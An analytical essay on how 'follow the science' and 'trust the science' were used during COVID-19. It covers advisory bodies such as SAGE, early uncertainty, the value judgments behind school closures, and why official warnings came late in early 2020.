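# "Trust the science" during COVID-19: contested expertise under uncertainty

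## Who gave pandemic advice and what the public was asked to trust

COVID-19 is the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, China, saw the first known cases at the end of 2019, and by March 2020 the virus was spreading on every inhabited continent. With no vaccine and few treatments, governments closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home. Ministers justified these measures by saying they were "following the science", and campaigners and commentators told the public to trust the science.

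Both phrases are requests for deference, which means believing or doing something because experts say so, without judging the evidence oneself. They also blur the distinction between findings, recommendations and policies. A finding is what the evidence shows, for example that the virus spreads more easily indoors. A recommendation is what an expert advises doing about it, such as meeting outside. A policy is what a government decides, such as closing pubs on Friday. At least in principle, experts were responsible for findings and recommendations, and governments for policies.

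### The advisory bodies

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the health agency of the United Nations. It collects reports of outbreaks and publishes official advice, but it cannot order a country to close its schools. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which in 2020 was the highest level of alert under international health law.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease and writes guidance for doctors, schools, employers and the public. Some of its orders, mainly on quarantine and travel, are legally binding, but governors and mayors made most of the American rules on closures and masks. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) conducts and funds research but sets no public health rules. Americans heard from it often because its director, Anthony Fauci, sat on the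 White House coronavirus task force and spoke at the task force's briefings.

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members and meets only in a crisis. The government chief scientific adviser, then Patrick Vallance, convenes it, and in a health emergency the chief medical officer for England, then Chris Whitty, co-chairs it. SAGE met 105 times on COVID-19 between January 2020 and February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK public inquiry chair's report on political decision-making. In most earlier crises it had met no more than five times, according to *Science advice in a crisis* (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. SAGE's official output was minutes giving a consensus view, which Vallance and Whitty took to ministers.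 Economics was outside its remit, and the government set up no equivalent body for economic advice. Vallance told the inquiry that science advisers advise and ministers decide.

In practice the line between scientific advice and government shifted. Staff from the prime minister's office regularly sat in on SAGE from 20 February 2020, according to *Bespoke science*, a study of pandemic advisory committees. Vallance agreed at the inquiry that SAGE had ended up filling gaps in the government's strategy. In *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making*, Hodges, Caperchione and colleagues (2022) used official documents and press reports to compare Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK, and found advisers close to government in all four. The chairman of the Dutch expert team made its members speak with one voice, and ministers pressed him to defend measures they favoured, such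 as reopening primary schools.

### From the first reports to the end of the emergency

- 31 December 2019: the WHO learns of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan.
- 11 January 2020: Chinese researchers publish the genome of the new virus.
- 22 January 2020: SAGE holds its first, precautionary meeting.
- 30 January 2020: the WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern.
- 11 March 2020: the WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic.
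- 13 March 2020: the United States declares a national emergency.
- 16 March 2020: Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, asks people to avoid unnecessary contact.
- 23 March 2020: the UK enters its first national lockdown.
- 29 May 2020: the British government publishes the minutes of all SAGE meetings so far.
- 21 September 2020: SAGE advises a two-week "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and ministers decline.
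- 31 October 2020: Johnson announces a second lockdown for England.
- 8 December 2020: a British hospital gives the first dose of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine outside a trial.
- 24 February 2022: England ends its last domestic legal restrictions.
- 5 May 2023: the WHO ends the international emergency.
- 11 May 2023: the US public health emergency expires.

### What nobody knew in early 2020

In the first months of the pandemic, nobody knew how many people had been infected, so nobody could be sure what share of them would die. Suppose hospitals test 1,000 sick people and 30 of them die, an apparent fatality rate of 3 per cent. If another 4,000 people caught the virus but were never tested, the rate among everyone infected is 0.6 per cent. Hallett lists this rate, the infection fatality ratio, among the key numbers that were uncertain because early data were limited. Another was R, the average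 number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Modellers needed both to estimate how many people would die.

It was also unclear how much people without symptoms spread the disease. This mattered because telling people with a cough to stay at home may be enough if only they pass the virus on, but any measure has to reach everybody if people who feel well pass it on too.

Respiratory viruses can travel in droplets, which fall to the ground quickly, or in aerosols, smaller particles that stay in the air and can be inhaled. According to the science writer Philip Ball's *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* (2021), long experience with influenza suggested that droplets and contaminated surfaces caused most infections, so early advice focused on washing hands and keeping a distance. If aerosols mattered more than assumed, so did ventilation. By the summer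 of 2020 the WHO had accepted only that it could not rule out aerosol transmission.

Ball notes that in March 2020 nobody knew whether infection gave full or lasting protection against a second bout. This mattered in the UK, which had at first planned to slow the virus rather than stop it. Ball maintains that the plan unquestionably included reaching "herd immunity", the point at which so many people are immune that spread dies down. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, denied it. Vallance put the threshold at about 60 per cent of the population, and a plan to reach it through infection would work only if immunity lasted.

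### "Following the science"

Such appeals predate the pandemic. In September 2019 the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg asked the US Congress to listen to scientists instead of her. Ball writes that British ministers began saying "follow the science" in late February 2020 and repeated it often to reporters. On 16 March Johnson said the government's decisions would be "led by science". Hallett reports that some version of the phrase came up at 15 of the 30 government press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April.

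There was a decent case for saying that ministers were "following the science". The Independent's *Patrick Vallance says ministers knew 'following the science' mantra was damaging* reports that Vallance welcomed the phrase at first because it showed that ministers were listening to scientists, which he said does not always happen in government. Arlene Foster, who was Northern Ireland's first minister when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that the idea worked as a comfort blanket for society, assuring people that leaders were acting rationally on the best available evidence. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, defended the phrase as true. Outside Britain, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said in March 2020 that the answer to every question began with the knowledge and experience of experts. Hodges and colleagues argue that politicians in all four countries they studied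 needed scientific backing to justify measures that cut so deeply into people's lives.

A minister who says "we are following the science" is describing how the government makes decisions, while "trust the science" tells listeners what to do, and it came more often from campaigners and ordinary enthusiasts. In *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, O'Connor, O'Connell and colleagues (2021) analysed 952 newspaper articles and 603 tweets from the island of Ireland, dated January to May 2020. Some of the tweets told people without scientific training to keep quiet and listen to the experts. Others contrasted scientists with politicians and promised to listen only to the scientists. In the United States the instruction became an election theme. In September 2020 Joe Biden, the Democratic candidate for president, said that he trusted vaccines and scientists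 but not Donald Trump. Ball writes that opinions about the pandemic there became markers of tribal allegiance.

The press also used the slogan, then began to question it. On 14 March 2020 a writer in the *Irish Independent* noted that the British and Irish governments both claimed to be following the science while doing different things, and asked which of them people in Northern Ireland should follow. By 18 April the *Irish Times* was warning readers about politicians who used "the science" as a "rhetorical shield". O'Connor and colleagues found that coverage of science was mostly positive, and that most criticism was about experts contradicting each other. They searched only for items containing the word-stem "scien", in a place where trust in science was already high, so the positive coverage they found may not be typical.

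Sasse (2020) reports in *As covid-19 has progressed, ministers have gone from hiding behind the science* that scientists came to dislike the phrase. It suggested that ministers could simply follow scientists' advice, when they should have been weighing it with other evidence, and scientists felt they were being set up as scapegoats. Dominic Cummings, formerly Johnson's chief adviser, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that Hancock had used the phrase so that he could blame the scientists if things went wrong (quoted in The Conversation). Cummings had left the government on bad terms, and his claim about Hancock's motive is an allegation. Hallett finds that, whatever ministers intended, the mantra obscured their accountability and may have contributed to the abuse some scientists received from the public.

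Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the slogan from 28 February 2020, after a conversation with Whitty, because many decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle. Hallett observes that the government's messages did not change accordingly. The 15 press conferences all came after that date.

The phrase "following the science" lost credibility as 2020 went on. Sasse and colleagues report that over the summer the Treasury designed Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme to fill restaurants, without consulting the government's leading epidemiologists. In September ministers rejected the circuit-breaker. Ball dates a new slogan, "listening to" the science, to around late summer, and says that by the end of the year nobody could credibly claim to be "following" it. His dating is an observer's impression, not based on a count like Hallett's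 for the spring. Vallance also recalled that the wording softened at some point to "informed by". Mark Drakeford, the first minister of Wales, said he had preferred that wording all along. Hallett recommends something like it, though she concedes that it still leaves out the other things ministers were weighing.

### Why people defer, and when expertise is contested

Almost nobody could have checked the science for themselves. Estimating a fatality rate takes blood surveys, death records and difficult statistics, and a person with a job and children had perhaps an evening to decide whether to visit a parent. Scientists are in the same position outside their own field. A modeller, for example, takes the virologist's word about the virus. But O'Connor and colleagues point out that scientists have some familiarity with how research gets checked, such as through peer review. Most other people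 have to rely on other signs that a scientist should be believed.

The prime minister was a layperson too. Vallance wrote in his diary in June 2020 that Johnson found the difference between relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. If a danger rises from one in a million to two in a million, for example, the relative risk has doubled but the absolute risk has hardly changed. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, argued for consensus advice. He told the inquiry that a non-scientist given a range of expert opinions will ask which one to listen to, and the country is then run on one person's view. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SAGE's modelling sub-group, thought the drawbacks of consensus were too great, because a single view steers policy towards one option and officials and ministers did not always hear about minority views. Hallett mostly sides with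 Van-Tam, but wants future minutes to give the level of confidence and explain any uncertainty, which SAGE did only occasionally. Whitty said SAGE should have labelled its statements high or low confidence from the beginning.

Deferring to experts is fairly easy when they agree, the evidence is settled, and evidence can answer the question. Early in 2020, often none of these conditions held.

Schools in the Republic of Ireland closed on 12 March, while those in Northern Ireland stayed open for another week. Both governments cited scientific advice. Their advisers might have read the evidence differently, or they might equally have agreed on the evidence and disagreed about how much disruption it justified. A parent in Newry, near the border, had no way of telling which, and appeals to "the science" didn't help because both governments made them.

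When experts changed their advice, the public could not easily tell whether they were responding to new evidence or dropping a claim that never had much support. Vallance called science a "moving body of knowledge", and scientists should revise their advice when new evidence arrives. But Ball criticises some of the early British advice for resting on intuition and being given with false confidence. His example is "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of a lockdown and so it should not start too early. SAGE's own behavioural scientists did not recognise the concept.

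People also took some of the experts' scenarios for forecasts. A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario works out what would happen under stated assumptions. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown. When the outcome was milder, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions, although the scenarios were not predictions.

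Many of the questions were not purely scientific. How long to keep children out of school depends partly on transmission and partly on a value judgment about how to weigh a lost term against a number of infections, and epidemiologists have no special authority on that judgment. Britain obscured this by publishing its scientific advice but not its economic advice, which, as Hallett notes, could lead people to think ministers had considered only the science. The economic advice was limited in any case. The Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that it had no estimate of the jobs or economic activity that would be lost with a lockdown, or of the losses without one.

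People who cannot check the evidence themselves can still ask whether other competent people have been able to, but in the first months of the pandemic the British public could not rely even on such outside checks. The government said it was following the science while SAGE's minutes and the names of its members stayed unpublished, partly because SAGE normally released minutes after a crisis had ended and partly because of worries about security and confidentiality. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, largely in response. Vallance, who started the process that led to publication, now says the papers should have come out from the start. Whitty also thinks publication should be the default, but he worries that if scientists are named, threats to them and their families could drive the best ones away from advising, which would also harm the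 public.

So the advisers had obligations too, and how much they could reasonably ask the public to believe them depends partly on how well they met those obligations. When was it right for people to defer to the experts in this pandemic, and what did the experts owe them in return?

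## The value judgments between a scientific finding and a policy

Epidemiologists have no special authority on how much a lost term of school matters. Yet in 2020 ministers, campaigners and some scientists often presented school policies as following directly from findings about infections.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument for closing schools in March 2020 went roughly like this:

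1. If people go on mixing as normal, hospitals will run out of intensive care beds.
2. Closing schools, along with other measures, would slow the virus enough to prevent that.
3. Preventing it matters more than the harm that closing schools would do.
4. So the government should close the schools.

The first two premises are findings, or at least forecasts. The third is a value judgment, which people usually left out. The conclusion doesn't follow without it, because someone could accept both forecasts and still want the schools open.

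Trotter (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Authority of Science*, calls it false to present lockdowns as conclusions from science. He argues that two reasonable people who agree on every fact will still choose differently if one will run large risks to keep their freedom and the other puts safety first. He also calls the slogan propaganda, which is harder to defend, because people often leave out obvious premises without objection, as in "the bridge is cracked, so close it".

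An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine considers a better defence of the slogan. If you are driving to a hotel and a friend who knows the area says "turn left", it would be absurd to reply that you make the decisions and your friend should stick to the facts. Most people wanted to stop the pandemic, so perhaps scientists could give directions too. This might even serve democracy, if ministers would otherwise give in to a powerful business lobby.

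The essay then rejects this defence. The driver has one goal, but governments also had to consider jobs, routine medical care and people's relationships. And the friend knows the road, whereas scientists early in the pandemic were more like a passenger trying to remember a lost map under pressure. The driver should probably still listen to such a passenger, but also has to ask how sure the passenger is and what happens if the passenger is wrong.

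### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In 1953, the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, we want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices that scientists make earlier in a study, such as how to classify ambiguous data.

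Algebra shows how the evidence needed to justify a precaution depends on the losses from acting and from not acting. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real and *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts. The precaution causes its own loss, *C*, whether or not the threat is real, and it averts a share *e* of *L*.

- Expected loss without the precaution: *pL*
- Expected loss with the precaution: *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

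The precaution is worth taking when the second figure is smaller than the first. Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves *C* < *peL*, and dividing by *eL* gives the rule:

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

If the precaution costs 1, the loss is 50 and the precaution averts half of it, the government should act once the probability of the threat exceeds 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4 per cent. A government that follows this rule will often pay for precautions it turns out not to need. At a probability of 5 per cent, for example, it should act even though there will be no threat nineteen times out of twenty.

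This makes such decisions hard to judge even afterwards. In the 2021 essay *Unmasking Scientific Expertise*, Mills describes how President Gerald Ford launched a programme to vaccinate the whole country in 1976, after a swine flu virus infected more than 200 recruits at an American army base. The programme cost $137 million and reached some 40 million people. Reports of a rare nerve disorder followed, and the epidemic never came. Critics and defenders both knew there had been no epidemic, but they judged the decision differently. An opinion piece in the *New York Times* called the programme a fiasco, while an article in a public health journal thirty years later still defended the decision on the grounds that, with lives at stake, it was better to overreact than underreact.

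Suppose two ministers are deciding whether to close schools for a term, and their scientists put the probability of an epidemic at 10 per cent. The first minister scores the harm of a lost term at 1 and the epidemic harm that closing would prevent at 25. She therefore thinks closing is justified if the probability is above 1/25, or 4 per cent, so she closes the schools. The second minister accepts the 10 per cent estimate but thinks a lost term is five times as bad, because some children will never catch up. His threshold is 5/25, or 20 per cent, so he keeps the schools open.

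He would also reach 20 per cent if he scored the lost term at 1 but thought closing schools would avert only a tenth of the loss, which would be a factual disagreement. Anyone who hears only that he rejected the closure can't tell whether he disputes the evidence or weighs the harms differently. The parent in Newry had the same difficulty with two governments. Mills thinks different weighing explains why Japan and China took up masks while American officials were still advising against them. But he infers this from the lack of any special evidence in Asia, and officials there may simply have read the same evidence differently.

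The rule is only a rough guide. It needs a common unit for deaths and lost schooling, it leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, and it adds up harms regardless of who suffers them.

### Closing schools

Influenza is dangerous to children, so closing a school with an outbreak can protect its pupils. At an October hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a witness involved in the early planning explained that COVID-19 appeared at the time to be less dangerous to children. The main reason for closing schools was therefore to stop pupils passing the virus to other people.

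On 16 March 2020 SAGE discussed a paper in which modellers at Imperial College London projected that keeping hospitals within capacity would mean closing schools for about two thirds of the time, for at least 18 months, unless a vaccine arrived sooner. Two days later SAGE advised that the evidence supported closing schools nationally. Schools closed on 20 March, and the first lockdown followed on 23 March. Because so much else shut within days, it is very hard to tell how much of the later fall in infections came from closing schools. In the rule, *e* was a guess in March and stayed uncertain afterwards.

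Researchers have measured the learning loss better. In 2021 Engzell, Frey and Verhagen compared national test results in Dutch primary schools before and after an eight-week closure. The average pupil lost about a fifth of a school year, roughly as long as the schools had been shut, even though the Netherlands had short closures and excellent broadband. Losses were up to 60 per cent larger among children whose parents had little education. In 2023 Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell pooled 42 studies from 15 countries, most of them rich, and put the average loss at about 35 per cent of a school year. They also found larger losses among poorer children. These figures cover the whole disruption of the pandemic, so school closures may not account for all of the loss.

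The people who gained most from school closures were mostly not the people harmed by them. Old people faced the greatest risk of death, while children, who had no vote, lost schooling, and poor children lost the most. Closures also hurt parents who couldn't work from home. Supporters could answer that children can make up some lost lessons but a grandparent's death is permanent, and that overwhelmed hospitals would harm children too. Opponents could answer that the poorest children were the least likely to catch up. Better infection data would have shown how much protection the closures gave, but it would not have settled this argument.

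The cost also depended on what governments did next. Cardiff University's blog post *Following the science* (2020) makes this point about recessions. Research on the 2008 financial crisis found that unemployment raised death rates, but the size of the rise depended partly on whether a country had universal healthcare. The long-term harm of lost schooling also depends partly on whether a government pays for laptops and catch-up lessons. An epidemiologist who estimates *C* is therefore also guessing at future policy.

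Someone in the British government needed to weigh the two sides together, but mostly nobody did. The Government Office for Science, which supplied SAGE's secretariat, told the inquiry that advisers had considered the important arguments on both sides of closing schools. Hallett records that the Treasury modelled only individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work. In September 2020 a briefing paper for the chancellor described a circuit-breaker lockdown as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". It did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one, so it gave the rule's *C* but not its *peL*.

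### Believing experts and doing what they recommend

Bennett (2020), in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing something because an expert says it is true, from recommendation trust, which is believing that you should do something because an expert says you should.

Bennett gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that resuscitation works for about 20 per cent of people whose hearts stop outside hospital. A patient with good reason to think the doctor honest and competent has good reason to believe the figure. The doctor, having seen too many families go through a failed attempt, then recommends signing a form that refuses resuscitation. Even if the doctor has good reasons for this advice and the patient knows it, a patient who puts preserving life above almost everything else has no reason to sign. Bennett concludes that it is rational to follow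 an expert's recommendation only if you have good reason to think it is in your interest.

A person can accept every figure an epidemiologist gives and still reasonably refuse the advice. Scientists can't earn trust in their advice just by publishing their data and methods, because openness shows that they are honest, not that they want what the public wants. Bennett would rather build the public's values into the way experts reach their advice. Where there is no time for that, he suggests spokespeople whom sceptical groups recognise as sharing their outlook. He admits that a dishonest government could use such spokespeople to mislead people.

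I think Bennett is right about the doctor, but public health is a harder case for him. Doctors advise patients for their own good, whereas much pandemic advice asked healthy people to give things up for others. Bennett uses "interest" broadly enough to include what a person cares about, so a teenager who loves his grandmother has a reason to stay at home. A teenager who cares about nobody at risk may have none, so a government would have to appeal to fairness or use the law.

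After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, crowds protested across the United States while many places still restricted gatherings. In June, more than a thousand people, many of them health professionals, signed an open letter drafted by infectious disease experts at the University of Washington. The signatories accepted that the protests could spread the virus and recommended masks and distancing. But they supported the protests as vital to public health, because they said racism damages the health of Black Americans. They said this support did not extend to protests against stay-at-home orders.

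The health professionals who signed the letter supporting the protests had a serious argument. COVID-19 was killing Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans, and protest might save lives over many years if it led to reform. Banning protest also does serious harm in a democracy. Critics replied that health officials had been telling people to miss funerals and church services, and that the virus spreads in crowds regardless of their cause. The signatories were open about their values, but they signed as health professionals, and knowing how a virus spreads does not qualify anyone to rank political causes. A reader could reasonably trust what they said about transmission while disregarding their judgment about which protests were worth the risk.

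### Whether advisers should make recommendations

One way round the problem is for scientists to stop recommending policies. In *Science and policy in extremis*, Birch (2021) calls advice "normatively light" if it endorses no course of action, as in "if your goal is this, that would be an effective means". Advice that does endorse one, such as "close the schools now", is "normatively heavy".

Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team and sat on SAGE, told a parliamentary committee in March 2020 that SAGE did not recommend policy. Birch checked this against SAGE's papers and found it was only partly true. In late February SAGE mostly gave light advice. It called the choice between starting with strict measures and starting with mild ones "a political decision", although it also depended on epidemiology, which makes it what Birch calls a "mixed judgment". On 5 March SAGE wrote that "the science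 supports" isolating cases and their families, which is close to a recommendation. By 16 March the Imperial paper described suppressing the epidemic as the "only viable strategy", and SAGE's modelling sub-group agreed that the government should adopt it as soon as practical.

The missing premise is a value judgment behind the word "viable". The modellers had projected that milder measures would overwhelm hospitals, and they judged this to be worse than many months of closed schools. Most people in Britain might well have shared that judgment, but voters could not have removed the modellers if they disagreed. Ministers who adopt such advice can explain their decision only by saying that they trusted their advisers. Birch calls this an accountability gap, because nobody answers to the public for the value judgment. He argues that in normal times this gap is a good reason for advisers to keep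 their advice light on value judgments.

Birch makes an exception for grave emergencies. Advisers may recommend a specific action if they have good reason to think it is the best available way to prevent a terrible outcome, if a neutral list of options would not reliably get ministers to take it, and if the outcome would be bad enough to outweigh the loss of accountability. He thinks the advisers in mid-March met all three conditions. Some critics say the Imperial model was too tentative to justify its recommendation. Birch replies that since late February SAGE had expected hospitals to run out of beds, based on several models and the news from Wuhan and Lombardy.

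The weakness of the exception is that advisers have to decide for themselves whether it applies. On 5 March SAGE favoured milder measures because it feared that strict ones would lead to a worse wave in the autumn, so its members also thought they were averting a disaster. Birch answers that this belief was unjustified because it rested on poor worst-case planning assumptions. That may be right, but SAGE's members didn't see it at the time. I would keep the exception but ask advisers to state the value judgment along with the recommendation. "Close the schools, because we think overwhelmed hospitals would be worse" is almost as forceful as "close the schools", and a minister can see exactly which judgment is open to dispute.

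### Whether facts and values can be separated

Many philosophers of science doubt the assumption behind all this, that scientists can supply the facts and leave the value judgments to others. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a modeller who has to guess how many people will obey the rules. With little evidence, the modeller may lean towards whichever error seems less harmful, and the forecast then depends partly on a value judgment.

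Values also affect which forecasts modellers produce. John Edmunds, a modeller on SAGE, told the inquiry that the modelling sub-group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. This guess about what ministers would reject made it hard for ministers to weigh the option themselves.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can report its probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already objected that stating a probability means accepting a claim about the probability. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but Jeffrey's suggestion is mostly adequate for a government adviser. The two ministers can each apply their own threshold to "10 per cent", whereas an adviser who says "the evidence is sufficient" has made that judgment for them.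 The figure still depends on the modeller's guesses, so the adviser should also say how it would change if the guesses did.

The essay also replies that facts and values remain distinct even when they are mixed. If anything, the objection makes it more important that elected politicians decide, since scientists may be bringing in their own values without noticing.

In Bennett's summary, Douglas argues that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but must not stand in for evidence. A scientist who dreads school closures may ask for stronger proof that they work, but the dread is no reason to think that they don't. Bennett points out that this distinction doesn't help with recommendations, which have to rest directly on values.

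### What the inquiry heard about the slogan

Most of the scientific witnesses at the UK inquiry disliked the phrase "following the science". Whitty called it a misunderstanding and potentially misleading, because economic, social and political considerations had rightly informed decisions too. Vallance said the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". Angela McLean, who succeeded him as chief scientific adviser, thought the press conferences had made matters worse, because scientists stood beside the ministers and nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. Alex Thomas, the inquiry's expert witness on political decision-making, called the phrase "very damaging" and suggested that ministers had used it as a shield for unpopular decisions.

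Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, rejected the criticism, saying that scientists had offered advice and politicians had considered it before making a decision. That may well be an accurate account of his meetings, but the public heard only the slogan. Hallett sided with the critics, finding that the phrase implied a single, fixed scientific view and gave people too little information to judge which science the ministers were following, or why. As a good example, she quoted Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister of Scotland, who said in April 2020 that the science would never be exact and that her government would have to make "very careful judgments".

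Hallett wants future advisory groups to give ministers a menu of options, with advice on each, and leave the choice to them. This is close to Birch's light advice, and it works only if ministers say what they are trying to achieve, which they often didn't do in 2020. Robert Hoyle, a scientist advising the Welsh government, asked at his first meeting what the strategy was. The answer was essentially to reduce harm, and he told the inquiry he was never convinced that it became any clearer.

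## Why official warnings came late in January to March 2020

Official warnings arrived in stages over about ten weeks in early 2020. Health agencies seldom said anything plainly false. More often they said there was no clear evidence yet that something was happening, and many people took this to mean that it wasn't.

### From the first notices to the word "pandemic"

The WHO asked China for information about the Wuhan cases on 1 January, asked again the next day and got an answer on 3 January, according to the WHO's (2020) timeline of its own response. On 10 January it sent countries technical guidance and said the evidence suggested "no or limited human-to-human transmission", Medical Xpress (2020) reported. The agency was more reassuring two days later in a public notice, WHO's *COVID-19* (2020). It reported "no clear evidence" of spread between people and no known infections among health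 workers, and praised the quality of China's investigation.

On 14 January the WHO gave two different impressions of whether the new coronavirus was spreading between people. Maria Van Kerkhove, who led its technical work on the virus, told reporters in Geneva that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", according to UNOG's *New Coronavirus China* (2020), the UN press service's account of the briefing. The agency also tweeted that China's preliminary investigations had found "no clear evidence" of such spread. The tweet accurately described what China had reported but left out Van Kerkhove's caveat, and critics have quoted it ever since. A week later the WHO's regional office said it was "very clear" that there was at least some human-to-human transmission, partly because health workers had fallen ill.

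On 22 and 23 January Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, asked a committee of 15 outside experts whether to declare an international emergency. China had confirmed 557 cases. The committee's chairman, Didier Houssin, said half the members wanted a declaration because of the rising numbers (Down To Earth, *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'*, 2020). Several of the others thought they had too little information for an all-or-nothing decision, since the rules allowed no intermediate level of warning. Tedros did not declare an international emergency, saying the outbreak was "an emergency in China" but not yet a global one (Healio, *WHO*, 2020).

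By 30 January China had 7,711 confirmed cases, according to that day's WHO (2020) statement, nearly fourteen times as many as when the WHO's emergency committee had met a week earlier. Some of the increase came from delayed testing of people who were already ill. The virus had also spread between people in at least three other countries. The committee now advised declaring a public health emergency of international concern, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, did so.

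The most prominent American warning came on 25 February from Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases. She said at a briefing that the virus would spread in American communities and that the question was when (CDC, 2020). She had told her children at breakfast to prepare for "significant disruption of our lives" and had called the school superintendent to ask about online teaching. She also said that nobody knew whether the outbreak would be mild or severe, and that advice would change.

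The briefing angered President Trump, as Messonnier later confirmed to the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Within hours the health secretary, Alex Azar, held a second briefing. He promised to be "aggressively transparent" (Rev, 2020) and said the disease was contained. The next day the CDC identified the first American infection with no link to travel, and the White House began requiring the vice-president's office to approve media requests about the virus. The CDC's telephone briefings soon stopped and did not resume until mid-June.

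Governments had been under the WHO's highest legal alert for almost six weeks when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, citing its alarming spread and "alarming levels of inaction". The word "pandemic" had no legal force, though many people remember its use as the moment when the WHO raised the alarm. On 4 February Tedros had told governments that they had a "window of opportunity", with 99 per cent of cases still in China. The WHO was arguably a week or two late in January, but governments were mostly responsible for the inaction in February.

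### What a week of delay does

If infections double every three days, a government that acts a week later faces about five times as many infections, because a week contains 7/3 doublings and 2 to the power of 7/3 is about 5. After a two-week delay the multiple is about 25, and after three weeks it is 128.

Birch cites later modelling that puts total infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 on 2 March and 1.9 to 2.3 million on 23 March, which means they doubled every 3.2 to 3.3 days. SAGE's planning draft of 4 March assumed a doubling time of four to six days. At five days, 24,000 infections on 2 March would have grown to about 440,000 by 23 March instead of roughly 2 million. SAGE's members therefore thought they had more time than they did.

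### Chinese data and waiting for proof

The WHO cannot inspect a country without an invitation, and in January it depended on what Beijing chose to share. Its international mission did not enter China until mid-February. In June 2020 the Associated Press published recordings of internal meetings at which WHO officials complained that they were getting very little information, at a time when the agency was praising China in public. The agency's defenders reply that public criticism might have ended what cooperation there was.

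Researchers outside China could estimate the size of the outbreak without relying on the official case count. On 17 January a team at Imperial College London did this using the three infected travellers from Wuhan who had been detected abroad. Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people and sent some 3,300 passengers abroad each day. If each infected person had about ten days in which to travel before the illness was detected, the chance of any one of them flying abroad was 33,000 in 19 million, or roughly 1 in 575. Three cases abroad therefore implied around 1,700 in Wuhan, with a plausible range from about 400 to 4,500, compared with the 41 that China had confirmed.

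Dependence on China therefore largely explains the tweet of 14 January, but it cannot explain the delay in February. In *Module 2 Report*, her November 2025 statement on publishing the UK inquiry's findings, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" and said that the warning signs were there once scientists knew that China had far more cases than it was reporting and that the virus had left the country.

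Waiting for confirmation did more harm because officials were often not looking for the evidence they were waiting for. On 25 February Messonnier said that the United States had "no spread in the community". At the time the CDC was mainly testing people who had travelled to affected areas or had been in contact with a known case. Its test kits were faulty, and only 12 state and local health departments could run the test. Under those rules, officials would have missed most community spread. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response at the request of the WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have told countries in January to assume the virus was spreading between people until shown otherwise. That precaution would have been worth taking even if the probability of such spread was fairly low.

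### Fear of panic

The best evidence that fear of panic held back warnings is a taped interview on 19 March, in which President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had wanted to play the virus down to avoid creating a panic. Six weeks earlier he had told Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even severe flu. When the recordings came out that September, Trump said that a leader has to keep people calm. He could also cite in his defense the restrictions on travel from China that he announced on 31 January, when the WHO was advising against such measures.

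At the WHO, fear of panic is harder to separate from a judgment about the facts. On 24 February Tedros said that the word "pandemic" did not yet fit the facts and might cause fear. The first reason, if he believed it, was enough for him to avoid the word.

Officials still worry that openness can do harm. The British government broadly accepted Hallett's recommendations in March 2026, including one on publishing technical advice. But in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), it added that full disclosure may be wrong where sharing advice "could drive unintended or harmful outcomes". Messonnier's briefing, in which she asked families to ring the school and think about childcare, is a partial test of that idea. Share prices fell sharply that day, but they had already fallen the day before on news from Italy.

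### The 2009 flu and the price of a false alarm

In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, which turned out milder than feared. The following year the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. British officials had published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and the eventual count was 457.

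A direct link between this and officials' decisions in 2020 is hard to document, though they may well have remembered it. The WHO's account of the split in January gives other reasons: limited information and the lack of an intermediate alert. The influence of flu is much clearer in the plans. SAGE adapted its worst case from one for pandemic influenza, and Messonnier quoted 2017 flu guidelines on 25 February.

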